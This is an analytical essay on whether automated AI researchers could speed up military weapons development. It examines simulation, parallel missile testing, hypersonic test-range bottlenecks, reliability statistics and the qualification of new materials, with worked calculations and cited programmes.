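Boeing discovered the wing rock in flight, when it already had two aircraft in tests. It presents the early discovery as a success for its method, which is fair, since building a prototype quickly let the company find the fault sooner. For the escape system, the Air Force fired ejection seats from a sled on a track. *US Air Force Completes Final T-7A Red Hawk Escape System Sled Test* (Comoglio, 2026) describes the last of these tests, which simulated an ejection at 550 knots and came almost ten years after the prototype's first flight.

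Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, told reporters in 2023 that digital engineering had been "over-hyped". He guessed that it saves about 20 percent of time and money, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, which would shorten schedules by a factor of 1.25. He trusted digital models for small improvements to familiar designs, but thought completely new systems needed at least as much real-world testing as before. The T-7A's escape system was one example.

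### A limit of simulation, or poor use of it

GAO's findings for 2026 give some support to the view that the Pentagon simply uses these tools badly. Only four of the 48 programmes it reviewed had or planned a full digital twin, a computer model of a particular physical system, updated with data from that system. Another four planned a version without real-time data. Four programmes had started or planned testing of a complete digital prototype in simulated operating conditions. At least 30 of the 41 programmes to which the question applied had tested or would test a physical prototype in real conditions, but only five planned to connect that test to suitable digital tools.

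The T-7A has no digital twin. Boeing has a digital model of the aircraft, but the Air Force doesn't plan to develop it into a twin. GAO thinks a twin could have reduced the risk of starting production before tests are complete. The T-7A's failures therefore can't show how well an aircraft would do with the best available digital methods.

Programmes gave GAO practical reasons for the low numbers. A digital twin needs a lot of money, software and skilled staff at the start, when budgets are tight. Contractors may own the data, older systems may not connect to the new model, and secret programmes have to move data by hand between separate networks. The Mitchell Institute (2024), an aerospace think tank, also cites cultural resistance and the difficulty of validating the models.

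Automated researchers might quickly end this shortage, because they could do much of the skilled work, such as writing the models, connecting them to older systems and checking them for mistakes. They could do less about a company that refuses to share its data. The models would also still need validation, because a digital twin needs data from the physical system, which somebody has to build first. The US Army's new assault aircraft, FLRAA, is one of the four programmes with a full twin under way. It received two virtual prototypes in July 2025, but the Army doesn't expect a first flight until early 2028.

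Both explanations are partly right. Poor use of simulation accounts for some of the missing savings, and a military with thousands of tireless software engineers could do much better than 20 percent. But the wing rock and the escape system involved physical behaviour that engineers find hard to predict, and even a better-organised programme would have had to test both.

### Software that learns in simulation

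Simulation is more likely to replace physical tests for control software than for airframes. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, had teams train AI pilots in simulated dogfights and then install them in the X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter. Over 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, the teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. By the end, the AI was flying practice dogfights against a human pilot in another F-16, with safety pilots on board the X-62A.

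An AI pilot can practise millions of times in simulation, far more than any fleet of aircraft would allow. It then needs only enough real flights to find out where the simulation was wrong. Developers can also prepare it for these errors by training it on many simulated aircraft that differ slightly in weight, drag and response time. If the real aircraft falls within that range, the AI pilot should still work even though no single simulation matched the aircraft exactly.

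This approach depends on knowing roughly how wrong the simulation might be. Engineers have decades of flight data on the F-16, so they could choose a sensible range of errors. With a new hypersonic vehicle, they might choose too narrow a range and not discover the mistake until a flight failed. The teams also kept changing the X-62A's software between flights, so it is an example of using simulation and flight tests together. It suggests that engineers could develop new software for existing aircraft very quickly, but it doesn't show how much faster they could develop a new aircraft.

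### Whether superhuman researchers would write better simulators

All these examples involve simulators that people wrote. Superintelligent researchers might find more efficient ways to solve the equations, or better theories to replace constants that engineers now fit to data. Miller describes how nuclear weapons scientists replaced adjustable constants with models based on measured physics. This took decades, and much of the work was intellectual.

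Researchers wouldn't need to test every weapon if they could measure the underlying physics once and calculate the rest. For example, a measurement of how a metal behaves at high temperature would be useful for every later design that uses that metal. Small laboratory experiments might provide many of these measurements much faster than full flight tests.

Suppose each new missile design normally needs eight test flights. If researchers first used 30 flights to collect data for an excellent simulator, each design would then need only two. The first design would take 32 flights instead of eight, but by the fifth, the total would be 40 with either method. By the fiftieth, the researchers would have used 130 flights instead of 400.

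A country that wanted many variants of a familiar missile would therefore save about two-thirds of its flights, but one that wanted many new kinds of weapon would save less if each kind depended on physics that the earlier measurements didn't cover. It might have to repeat the initial measurements several times and never reach the fifth design. The figures are invented, but the same trade-off would apply to any simulator that needs a large set of new data.

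The main uncertainty is how much data a superhuman researcher would need. People often choose experiments badly or record them poorly, so there is probably a lot of room for improvement. Designers could also make weapons easier to predict by avoiding shapes that cause complicated airflow and dividing the weapon into parts they can test separately. These choices might rule out some of the fastest or lightest designs. Testing only the parts would also leave the complete missile untested, and faults such as the AARGM-ER's software problems can appear only when all the parts work together.

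## Whether prototypes and tests can be run in parallel

Missile makers who can't avoid physical tests could still save time by running many at once. A company with 20 identical missiles and enough range space might fire them all in a week. But if the first missile fails because of a design fault, the other 19 probably have the same fault, and engineers would learn little from firing them. Parallel tests therefore save the most time when engineers can plan them all before seeing any results.

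Hypersonic missiles, which fly faster than Mach 5 and can manoeuvre on the way to the target, make a good case study because the United States has tried to develop several of them quickly. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Army's Long-Range Hypersonic Weapon (LRHW)* (2026) cites a study in which the Congressional Budget Office concluded that engineers need extensive flight tests of these missiles to learn how materials, electronics and airflow behave at temperatures up to 3,000°F (about 1,650°C).

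### One round of building and testing

Prototype testing goes in rounds. Technicians build a missile and fit it with instruments, a crew fires it, and engineers analyse the data and change the design for the next round. The flight is the shortest part. In a test the Pentagon announced in June 2024, a missile travelled more than 2,000 miles from Hawaii to the Marshall Islands, a distance that takes about half an hour to cover at Mach 5.

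Building takes far longer. Officials expected the first eight operational missiles of this type to take 11 months to complete, according to GAO's *Hypersonic Weapons* (2024). Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to 'struggle' with key weapons development timelines* quotes GAO as blaming one delay on "missing, inconsistent, and unclear work standards" in production. AI could probably write clear instructions within hours, but it could do less about parts that arrive late.

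Safety analyses and instruments for the flight can also take months to prepare, according to rebuilding.tech's policy proposal *Closing the Hypersonic Testing Loop*. AI could do the safety calculations quickly, but technicians would still have to install and check the sensors.

After a failed flight test, the next one may have to wait until engineers have analyzed the failure. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Pentagon postponed a test in October 2022 to find out why the same type of missile had failed in June. AI could search the flight data and suggest causes within hours, but confirming the cause might take longer because engineers may need to reproduce the fault on the ground.

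Suppose a missile needs six rounds of building, flying, analysis and redesign, and each round takes four months, for a total of two years. If AI removes the two months of analysis and redesign from every round, the total falls to one year. Building and flying fill that year, so speeding up analysis further can't save any more time. To finish in a tenth of the original two years, the developers would have to complete each round in about 12 days or need fewer rounds.

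### Three hypersonic missiles

The Army's Long Range Hypersonic Weapon (LRHW) and the Navy's Conventional Prompt Strike (CPS) use the same missile, the one that flew from Hawaii. A rocket accelerates a glide body and releases it, and the glide body steers to the target. The Army planned three flight tests before delivering the first battery in fiscal year 2023. The tests went as follows, according to GAO and the Congressional Research Service.

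| Date | What the services tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | Booster rocket carrying the glide body | Booster failed before it could release the glide body |
| June 2022 | Complete missile | Failed in flight |
| Next three attempts | Complete missile | Failed during the launch sequence |
| June 2024 (announced) | Complete missile from a ground stand | Success |
| December 2024 | Complete missile from the Army's launcher | Success |
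| April 2025 | Complete missile with the Navy's launch method | Success |
| March 2026 | Complete missile from Cape Canaveral | Success |

The services made five attempts to fly the complete missile between June 2022 and June 2024, or about one every six months. Officials blamed the three launch failures on problems integrating the missile with its launcher. Automated researchers might have prevented some of these failures, since engineers can check for many such problems on the ground. The Navy added several smaller tests before the next flight, and running them from the start might have saved a year or more.

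The failures also led the services to pause missile production until a flight succeeded. CPS officials told GAO that the stops and starts made it hard for the contractor to keep the same workers in the same jobs. A failed test can therefore slow production of missiles for later tests. In November 2026, Lieutenant General Frank Lozano called the Army's first battery "fully fielded", about three years late, according to Forces News' *Much-delayed Dark Eagle hypersonic long-range missile ready to go, says US General*. He expects the next two batteries to reach full capability faster.

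The Air Force's Hypersonic Attack Cruise Missile (HACM) has an engine that takes in air at hypersonic speed. The programme began in September 2022 with the most mature design from an earlier research project, and officials planned extra flights because they assumed some would fail. The Air Force has since cut the number of planned flights from seven to five. Officials told GAO there was "effectively zero margin" left in the schedule, and that one serious failure would probably keep them from finishing all five flights within the programme's five years.

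GAO expected the first flight by March 2026. In October, Trevithick and Altman reported in *First Release Of USAF's New HACM Hypersonic Cruise Missile Has Happened* (2026) that an aircraft had released a HACM over an Australian range. The Air Force didn't give a date, and it is unclear whether the missile flew under its own power, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *U.S. Air Force tests new Mach 7 hypersonic cruise missile in Australia* (2026).

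To save time, the HACM programme has tested parts while engineers were still finishing the design. The Air Force also plans to start buying missiles before flights have demonstrated everything the missile should do, and has asked for $404 million for this in fiscal year 2027, as DefenseScoop reports. Overlapping steps like this risks rework if tests fail. Suppose it saves six months if the parts pass but adds nine months if they fail. It then saves time on average only if the chance of failure is below 40 percent. At 10 percent, the average saving is 4.5 months. AI that predicted failures more accurately could help developers choose which steps to overlap, and might save time even if every step took as long as before.

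### Replacing a sequence with a batch

Many cheap prototypes can sometimes replace a sequence of expensive ones. Suppose engineers want the thinnest heat shield that will survive a flight. They have 64 thicknesses to choose from and know that the thickest one works. If they fly one missile per round, testing the middle of the remaining range, each flight halves the possibilities and they finish in six rounds. With three missiles per round, they can divide the range into quarters and finish in three rounds.

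| Missiles per round | Rounds | Total missiles | Time at 4 months a round | Time at 2 months a round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 24 months | 12 months |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 12 months | 6 months |
| 7 | 2 | 14 | 8 months | 4 months |
| 63 | 1 | 63 | 4 months | 2 months |

Faster analysis and 63 missiles would shorten two years to two months, a 12-fold speedup that takes about ten times as many missiles. This assumes that a factory can build 63 missiles as quickly as one and that the test range has room for them all.

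It also assumes that engineers know what to ask before the first flight. They often don't, because they have to fix some faults before they can discover others. When the booster failed in October 2021, the glide body could not be tested. If the fault lay in the booster's design, ten launches that day would all have failed and produced no data about the glide body.

Developers can avoid some of this by testing the parts separately. George Rumford, who directs the Pentagon's Test Resource Management Center, told Congress in 2025 that hypersonic programmes used to fly a new material or GPS unit for the first time in a test of the full weapon. They might manage only one such test a year. Rumford's centre now runs the Multi-Service Advanced Capability Hypersonics Test Bed (MACH-TB), which flies experiments on cheaper vehicles. The U.S. Navy says one MACH-TB flight carried technologies from government,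 universities and industry.

Yudkowsky and Soares recommend combined tests like these. For heat shields, engineers might put several materials on one vehicle and measure them all in the same flight. But a test of separate parts might not have revealed the problem between the LRHW missile and its launcher.

Changing the order of the tests can also help. The Air Force originally planned to launch its new intercontinental missile, Sentinel, from a silo on its first flight. It now plans to make the first five flights from a pad above ground, starting in 2027, and the first silo launch in mid-2030. This lets engineers test the missile while others are still working on the silo. Finding such rearrangements is a planning problem, and AI could be very good at it.

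Building a large batch too early can waste a lot of money. The US Army made almost 10,000 augmented-reality headsets under its IVAS programme, and soldiers found them hard to wear and no better than their existing equipment. The Army will never issue those headsets. AI could have designed a better headset, but the developers would still have needed to test a few with soldiers before making thousands.

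### Proving that a weapon is reliable

Once a design is settled, parallel testing becomes much easier, because the developers mainly want to know how often the weapon works. A weapon with reliability R succeeds n times in a row with probability Rⁿ. To show a reliability of at least R with confidence C, the developers need enough successes that a weapon below that standard would have had a chance of at most 1 − C of achieving them all. If there are no failures, the number is:

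n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

For 90 percent reliability with 90 percent confidence, this gives ln(0.1)/ln(0.9), or 21.9, so the developers need 22 successes. The table shows the results for other reliability levels at 90 percent confidence, and the time from first flight to last at PrSM's early rate of about one every two months.

| Reliability to show | Successes needed, with no failures | Time at one flight every two months |
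|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11 | 1.7 years |
| 90% | 22 | 3.5 years |
| 95% | 45 | 7.3 years |
| 99% | 230 | 38 years |

No flight in the table depends on the result of another, so a country with enough missiles and range space could fly them all within a few weeks. This is realistic for small missiles. The Army expects to use up 240 test missiles to develop a new short-range air defence weapon, though two companies with competing designs will share them. By contrast, the prototyping phase of CPS included only four complete missiles for flight tests.

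So few flights provide only weak evidence of reliability. Even if all five HACM flights succeed, engineers could be 90 percent confident from those flights alone only that the missile works at least 63 percent of the time. The figure is 56 percent for the shared Army and Navy missile, counting its four successful flights but not its earlier failures. Engineers also have evidence from ground tests and simulations, so their overall confidence may be higher.

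A failure that forces a redesign restarts the count of successful flights, because the earlier flights tested a different missile. Even a missile that works 95 percent of the time has only about a one in three chance of succeeding 22 times in a row. If the failure doesn't lead to a redesign, the developers can keep their earlier results and fly more missiles, but they then need 38 flights in total, with only that one failure, to show the same 90 percent reliability. Automated researchers could help them decide whether a redesign affects the whole missile or just one part that they can retest on the ground.

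Developers can do much more work in parallel by testing parts on the ground. Suppose a missile has ten parts that all have to work. If each is 99 percent reliable, the missile is about 90 percent reliable. Showing that every part is 99 percent reliable takes 230 tests of each, or 2,300 in total, but these could run day and night on many test benches. The developers would still need some flights of the complete missile.

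Missile production may limit parallel testing more than the test range does. If a factory takes 11 months to build eight missiles, it needs about two and a half years to build 22 at that rate, even if the range crew can then fire them all in a week.

Militaries don't always wait for this kind of proof. In *Long Range Hypersonic Weapon (LRHW)*, the Pentagon's test office (DOT&E) said it didn't expect enough data for a full evaluation until early 2027, after the Army had fielded the first battery. A country that feared losing an AI arms race might accept even less evidence. It would reach initial capability sooner, but its commanders wouldn't know how many missiles to fire at each target.

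### Crowded tunnels and ranges

Running tests in parallel also requires places to run them. The aerospace professor Iain Boyd told Aerospace America that the United States flew only about one hypersonic test a year for some 20 years. In 2022, the Pentagon set a goal of increasing flights from about 12 a year to 50, according to C4ISRNET's *Airborne Range Hawks enabling more hypersonic flight tests* (2024). The proposal from rebuilding.tech puts the starting figure at five, perhaps because it counts different flights, and China's rate at 20 times the American one.

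GAO counted six American hypersonic weapon programmes in 2024. If they shared 12 flights a year equally, each would get two and would take 11 years to complete 22 reliability flights. With 50 flights a year, each would get about eight and could finish in under three years. In practice the programmes would take longer than that, because many of the extra flights would carry experiments instead of complete weapons.

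Ground tests also have queues. The rebuilding.tech proposal quotes industry participants who found nearly every suitable wind tunnel booked at least a year ahead. The country has roughly 40 ground facilities suitable for hypersonic work, many of them decades old. At most five are working arcjets, tunnels that use an electric arc to heat the air enough to test heat shields.

GAO warned in a report that programmes that can't get time in the right wind tunnel may have to wait, fly more tests or choose more cautious designs (quoted in Defense News, *Ambitious flight test schedule for hypersonic weapons at risk*, 2021). A shortage of tunnels can therefore lengthen the queue for flight tests. Automated researchers might lengthen both queues by proposing more designs worth testing, unless they also became better at rejecting bad ones.

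Sometimes tests are held up by a shortage of ordinary equipment rather than specialised facilities such as wind tunnels. The Air Force's new nuclear cruise missile, LRSO, fell four months behind largely because the old aircraft that carry it on test flights were often out of service. The programme had flown nine tests since October 2024 and would have to fly at least twice as often to complete the remaining 27 before September 2027. Faster aircraft repairs would help it do that.

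### How quickly people can build prototypes

Developers must order some prototype parts months or years before they need them. A large metal part may also need its own tooling, such as moulds and fixtures, before a factory can make even one. If developers change the part's shape after a test, the factory may have to change the tooling too.

3D printing can remove some of this work, because the printer builds a part directly from a computer file. DART AE, an experimental Australian vehicle, has an airframe printed entirely from heat-resistant alloys. It flew from Virginia on 27 February 2026 and exceeded Mach 5, according to Janes (2026). The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit expects printing to make more test vehicles available (*Cassowary Vex Mission Success*). The flight shows that a printed airframe can work at these speeds, but not how much time printing saved.

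Recent projects have reached their first tests at very different speeds.

| Weapon | Milestone | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| ARMD, a demonstration missile | First flight, March 2026 | About 8 months |
| ERAM, a low-cost cruise missile | Test with a live warhead, January 2026 | Under 16 months from the first contract |
| PrSM | First prototype flight, December 2019 | 33 months from authorisation |
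| HACM | First confirmed release, by October 2026 | Up to 4 years from the programme's start |

The ARMD figure comes from SOFX's *Air Force Flies First Hypersonic Missile on Storable Liquid Engine* (2026), and the ERAM figure from the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances standoff cruise missile program with live-fire test*. These times have different starting points, and some of the weapons are harder to build than others. ARMD reached only supersonic speed on its first flight, although its makers intend it to be hypersonic. Still, without superhuman AI, people built it about four times faster than the first PrSM prototype, which suggests that many programmes could reach a first flight much sooner.

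Automated workshops could also make parts overnight and inspect them during production. They would help most with parts that general-purpose machines can produce. A rocket motor needs its own production line and safety precautions, so an automated workshop couldn't simply switch to making one.

Cheaper missiles would make large batches more practical. In August 2026, the US Navy ordered 50 early units of Blackbeard, a hypersonic missile from the start-up Castelion, for about $90 million, including engineering and other support. Fifty missiles would be enough for two sets of 22 reliability flights. But Castelion expects to finish the work in August 2028, so building the batch could take two years, however quickly the Navy then tested it.

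### Whether AI could build more test capacity

If tunnels and ranges are the bottleneck, automated researchers could help a country build more of them. But unless the country starts early, as Lavelle recommends, construction would use up part of the decade in which a century of progress is supposed to happen.

Suppose new facilities take three years to build and then allow five times as many tests. Over ten years, a country would complete 38 years' worth of tests at the old rate (3 + 7 × 5), an average of 3.8 times the old rate. To average ten times the old rate over the decade, the new facilities would have to allow about 14 times as many tests. Higher throughput also wouldn't shorten a sequence in which each test depends on the last.

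MACH-TB, a hypersonic test bed, illustrates how quickly test capacity can grow. The Pentagon awarded the first contract in 2022, and the first test vehicle flew in 2023, according to NSTXL's *Propelling Hypersonic Innovation Forward*. Flights could start that soon partly because the programme used an existing commercial launch site. Growth has taken longer, and AVweb's *Pentagon Expands Hypersonic Testbed*, on contracts for the programme's second phase, still describes 50 flights a year as a goal. Another contract for that phase is worth up to $1.45 billion over five years, according to Space Insider's *Kratos Secures $1.45B Contract for MACH-TB 2.0 Hypersonic Test Bed*.

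Reusable vehicles could raise the test rate without requiring a new factory for each increase. Stratolaunch's Talon-A, an uncrewed vehicle that lands on a runway, flew faster than Mach 5 in December 2024 and again within three months, according to Seapower (2025). These were the first American flights of a reusable hypersonic test vehicle since the crewed X-15 programme ended in 1968. The X-15 made nearly 200 flights in about nine years, or more than 20 a year, so a much higher rate was possible even with older technology. A reusable vehicle can test sensors, materials and software, but developers still have to use up real missiles to show that they work.

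Some improvements would need hardly any construction. The Pentagon is replacing the ships that track test flights, which take days to get into position, with converted Global Hawk drones. The rebuilding.tech proposal suggests that better safety simulations could shrink the area that a range has to clear for each flight, which might let ranges fit in more tests. Automated researchers would be well suited to improving these simulations, since the work is mostly calculation.

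AI could also help keep old facilities running. An inspector general's report found unreliable equipment and obsolete parts at the Pentagon's top hypersonic test sites (Everstine, *Report Highlights Issues Facing DOD's Hypersonic Test Infrastructure*). An AI system could redesign a part that nobody sells any more, and a workshop could print it.

New tunnels and corridors would probably take longer. The rebuilding.tech proposal asks Congress to pay for a second hypersonic test track and to request a cost study for a new flight corridor, but doesn't estimate when the track or corridor would be ready. A large tunnel needs powerful compressors or heaters, and once it is built, engineers have to measure its airflow before they can trust its results. A robot laboratory for small samples should be faster to set up, because it can use ordinary buildings and commercial equipment. So a country might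 multiply its materials tests within a year or two but wait much longer for more tests of full-size engines.

Robots could speed up construction, but they would have to be built first. If factories produced a million of them a month by the end of 2028, as in *AI 2027*, most of these estimates would be far too cautious. Until robots are that plentiful, test sites would compete with data centres and weapons factories for construction workers and electrical equipment.

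### Whether rivals would notice

A country that tests many weapons at once may struggle to keep them secret. Ranges must warn ships and aircraft to stay away, and satellites can detect rocket launches. HACM's tests attracted attention even at Australia's remote Woomera range. *HACM Enters Flight Test Era Amid Schedule Pressure* (2026), a blog post that draws on Aviation Week, pointed to unusual flights there in March, more than six months before the Air Force confirmed any test.

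But outsiders can notice a launch without learning much about the weapon. Rocket Lab has flown its hypersonic test rocket seven times, and most details remain classified, according to Newswav's *The U.S. Military Is Already Deploying Suborbital Hypersonic Vehicles*. A busy range might make secrecy easier, because rivals would have to work out which of 50 flights a year mattered.

Speed also makes a leak less damaging. Foreign governments have had since at least 2021 to prepare for the Army's hypersonic missile. If a country fired 22 new missiles in one month and fielded the weapon soon afterwards, its rivals would know about it but have only months to respond. Secrecy matters more for a technology that stops working once the enemy knows about it, such as a new method of detecting submarines. Its developers might test it slowly and in private, even if they had the ships and sensors to test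 it faster.

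## How long new materials take to qualify

Some weapons depend on new materials, which can take longer to qualify than a missile takes to develop. Materials that withstand more heat let a jet engine run hotter and produce more thrust, and lighter armour lets a tank carry more protection. The National Research Council's *Materials Needs and R&D Strategy for Future Military Aerospace Propulsion Systems* (2011) credits better materials and blade designs with doubling the temperature of the gas entering jet turbines between 1940 and 2006.

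### From a predicted compound to an approved part

A computer can predict which combinations of elements should form a stable compound. Researchers then have to make a small sample and confirm that it is the intended compound. Next they need a process that gives the same result every time at the size of a real part. They measure the properties of samples from many batches, then build parts and test them in an engine or vehicle. Finally, an authority reviews the records and approves the part.

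Titanium aluminide went through most of these steps, although it came from laboratory work rather than a computer's prediction. It weighs about half as much as the nickel alloys it replaces in engines. According to the National Research Council, American laboratories were working on it in the 1970s, and GE developed its own version in the 1980s.

Making the material consistently was difficult. GE wanted aluminium to make up between 32 and 33.5 percent of the weight, but suppliers' ingots could be off by 3 percentage points either way. GE's engineers found a heat treatment that made the blades behave alike even when their aluminium content varied, and a supplier later learned to keep the aluminium within GE's range. The material also stretches only about 2 percent at room temperature before it breaks, so the engineers had to write new rules for designing blades. They ran a set of blades in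 an engine for 286 hours in 1993, took the engine apart, inspected the blades and ran them again.

GE then decided in 1997 not to use the blades in a new engine, because it doubted that the weight saving would justify the cost and its suppliers weren't ready. For the next seven years, the company's research on the material continued only because the Japanese government funded it. GE chose the material for another engine in 2004, and airliners using it began carrying passengers in 2011.

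So for about seven of the 23 years after GE saw the material's potential, there was no engine to put it in. A government in an arms race could have avoided that wait by paying for the work. It could also have spent less on mass production, which cost GE more than $85 million, compared with about $40 million for two decades of research, engine tests and certification.

### The usual ten to twenty years

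*Materials for a Non-Steady-State World*, a 2016 lecture on GE Aviation's methods, gives typical times for qualifying several kinds of material. The National Research Council gives similar times for military engines.

| Kind of material | GE Aviation lecture | National Research Council |
|---|---|---|
| Modified material, non-critical part | 2 to 5 years | 3 to 5 years |
| Modified material, critical part | 4 to 6 years | 5 to 8 years |
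| New material, critical part | 10 to 12 years | 9 to 13 years, or 14 to 18 and more with work on manufacturing |
| New class of material | 20 years or more | No separate figure |

The two columns aren't independent, because the lecture's ranges come from an earlier National Research Council report. Both columns show how long programmes have usually taken, including time spent waiting for money and customers, so the figures aren't minimum times.

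GE Aviation has twice developed a new alloy in less than the usual time. When the price of rhenium, a rare metal, rose fivefold, the company needed a turbine blade alloy with half as much of it. The new alloy, René N515, took two years from the start of the programme to certification, instead of the usual four to six. A turbine disc alloy called René 65 took four years instead of 10 to 12. According to the lecture, the teams saved time by doing tasks in parallel and completed every critical step.

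People achieved these two- to threefold speed-ups without advanced AI, but they had a lot of data. Their computer models for the blade alloy drew on thousands of tests over 25 years. Six months into the programme, after checking the models against small samples, they skipped the medium-sized trial batches and ordered full-size ones. If AI had done the first six months of work instantly, the other 18 months of casting, machining and testing would have remained, and the programme would have been only a third faster.

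Both alloys were variations on familiar ones. According to the lecture, halving the time for a completely new class of material is difficult unless somebody pays for an expensive project that explores many options at once. Automated researchers could make much of that exploration cheap, so they might save more years on new classes of material than on modified ones.

### Delay that more machines can remove

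Qualifying René 65 took 4,500 tests of its mechanical properties, totaling a million hours. Running them all on one machine would have taken 114 years. A thousand machines could finish in about six weeks if no single test lasts longer than that. The average test took nine days, and with enough machines, the total time would depend on the longest test.

Much of this testing measures variation between samples. For a part whose failure could destroy an aircraft, designers usually want a strength value that at least 99 percent of the material will exceed, with 95 percent confidence. If they make no assumption about how the strengths vary, the formula for missile reliability gives ln(0.05)/ln(0.99), or 299 samples, and they take the weakest result as the strength value. The samples also have to come from many batches, because 299 pieces of one ingot would not measure the variation between ingots.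 A country with enough furnaces and test machines could produce and test all the samples within weeks.

Extra machines help much less when engineers need to know how a material changes over time. Hot metal under load slowly stretches, a process called creep. A 10,000-hour creep test takes nearly 14 months, however many machines a laboratory has. Extra machines also don't speed up corrosion in seawater or chemical changes in stored rocket propellant.

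Fatigue, in which repeated loading makes cracks grow, falls in between. A machine that loads a sample 20 times a second applies ten million cycles in under six days. Some machines apply 20,000 cycles a second and finish in about eight minutes, but loading a sample that fast can heat it and gives corrosion less time to act between cycles. Tests of real parts are slower. GE's titanium aluminide blades went through 1,027 cycles in 286 hours of testing, or one every 17 minutes. At that pace, 10,000 cycles would take almost four months.

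### Ageing a material in an oven

Heat speeds up most chemical reactions, so engineers can store samples hot and learn in months what would otherwise take years. The Arrhenius relation gives the speed of a reaction:

k = A × e^(−E/RT)

Here k is the rate, T is the temperature in kelvin, R is the gas constant (8.314 joules per mole per kelvin), and A is a constant for the reaction. E is the activation energy, the barrier that molecules have to get over before they react. Dividing the rate in the oven by the rate in storage removes A:

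acceleration = e^((E/R) × (1/T_storage − 1/T_oven))

A rubber seal in a missile might age through a reaction with an activation energy of 80 kilojoules per mole. This reaction goes about 45 times faster in an oven at 65°C than in storage at 25°C, so just over five months in the oven represent 20 years in storage. At 100°C the reaction goes about 650 times faster than in storage, and the test takes 11 days.

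This large compression factor is valid only if the same reaction does the damage at both temperatures. At 100°C, a reaction that hardly happens in storage might destroy a seal that would have lasted for decades, leading engineers to reject a good material.

A test that underestimates aging is more dangerous than one that overestimates it. If a second reaction with an activation energy of 40 kilojoules per mole also weakens the seal, the oven at 65°C speeds up that reaction only about sevenfold. Five months in the oven then reproduce only three years of that reaction, and a seal that passes the test could fail after five years in storage. *Materials for a Non-Steady-State World* lists misleading accelerated tests among the usual risks of a new material.

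Engineers can look for this problem by testing at several temperatures. If one reaction controls the rate, the logarithm of the rate plotted against 1/T is a straight line, and a bend suggests that another reaction has taken over. But tests between 65°C and 100°C can't reveal a bend that starts at 50°C, and tests at lower temperatures take longer. Automated researchers might overcome this limitation by using very sensitive instruments to detect the first chemical changes in samples at normal temperatures. They could then work out which reactions matter before any had done much damage.

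### What automated discovery has achieved

AI has made its largest gains at the start of the process. In 2023, a Google DeepMind system called GNoME predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures and classified nearly 400,000 of them as stable. Those are the compounds in Generous and colleagues' comparison.

In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, the materials chemists Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful. They randomly picked ten compounds predicted to be stable and matched every one to a structure that chemists already knew. Many predictions put very similar metal atoms in separate, fixed positions, although in a real crystal those atoms would almost certainly mix. This error arises because the calculations assume a temperature of absolute zero, where mixing brings no advantage. Cheetham and Seshadri also counted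 almost 42,000 predicted compounds, or 11 percent, that contain radioactive elements such as actinium and plutonium.

They still thought the method was promising and welcomed the prospect of having more compounds to search. But GNoME covers only crystalline inorganic compounds, which leaves out the composites used in many heat shields and in light armour. It also predicts whether a compound is stable, but an engine designer needs to know, among other things, how the material cracks and whether a foundry can cast it.

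*From prediction to realization*, a review of AI in materials research, reports that AI had identified millions of stable structures by the time of publication, but researchers had made only several hundred of them. In *The data-only illusion in materials discovery*, Smit and Garcia (2026) blame this gap on scarce data and the complexity of synthesis, and want AI developers to build more chemical knowledge into their systems.

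Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory built the A-Lab to narrow this gap. Its robots mix and heat powders and take X-ray measurements of the product, and an AI system decides whether the recipe worked and what to try next. In 2023 the team reported making 41 new materials out of 58 targets in 17 days. Leeman, Liu and colleagues reviewed the results in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024) and concluded that none of the materials was new. They thought that two-thirds were probably known compounds whose atoms had mixed, and that the software had misread most of the X-ray patterns.

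The A-Lab's team published a correction in January 2026 (Dairaghi, 2026, *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals*). In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explain that they had used "new" to mean "new to the prediction platform", not necessarily new to science. They checked the X-ray patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of 40 successes, with the other four uncertain. The two groups therefore still disagree about what many of the samples were. If the team is right, the A-Lab made about two of its target compounds a day, which is evidence that it can synthesize compounds very quickly, but not that it can discover new ones quickly.

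Reading X-ray patterns is intellectual work, so better AI should make fewer of these mistakes. But it can't always identify a crystal from its pattern alone, because two different crystals sometimes give almost the same pattern. A laboratory then needs another kind of measurement, such as a chemical analysis of the sample.

Newer laboratories can handle a wider range of work. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory for Air-Sensitive Lithium Halide Spinel* (2026) describes a version of the A-Lab for materials that air would spoil. It has worked with 19 metals. According to *Materials Informatics* (2026), RoboChem, a system for making molecules, can find good recipes for 10 to 20 molecules in a week, which would take a student several months.

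*Self-Building Labs* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026) describes AI that sets up the laboratory itself. Given a scientific goal and photographs of the room, it builds a digital twin of the equipment, works out which skills the robots lack and trains the robots in them by trial and error. A person still supplied the starting information and approved the plan. Such a system could remove much of the engineering now needed to adapt a laboratory to each new experiment.

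The team tried the system on quantum dots, tiny crystals that glow. The system prepared 96 samples on one plate, moved the plate between machines, and kept it at 60°C for eight hours while an instrument measured the glow. A second plate and instrument would double the number of samples, but the run would still take eight hours. In the brightest sample, the crystals still seemed to be growing when the measurements ended.

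One widely quoted figure for AI's effect on materials research should be disregarded. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), by an MIT graduate student, reported that scientists at a large company discovered 44 percent more materials with AI's help. In May 2025, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the paper's data or findings.

The experiments with quantum dots, powders and molecules all stopped long before the stage at which ten suppliers provided 250 full-size forgings of René 65. Robots could help at that stage too, by cutting samples and loading test machines day and night, but so far the evidence of large speed-ups comes from making small samples.

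### Ways round the long tests

Engineers might calculate how a material will age instead of waiting to find out. The 2016 GE Aviation lecture listed things that models still needed to predict better, such as how small defects affect strength, how a full-size part differs from a laboratory sample, and how corrosion, fatigue and creep combine. Automated researchers could probably make progress on all of these. They would still have to validate the models on aged material, which exists for familiar alloys but not for new ones.

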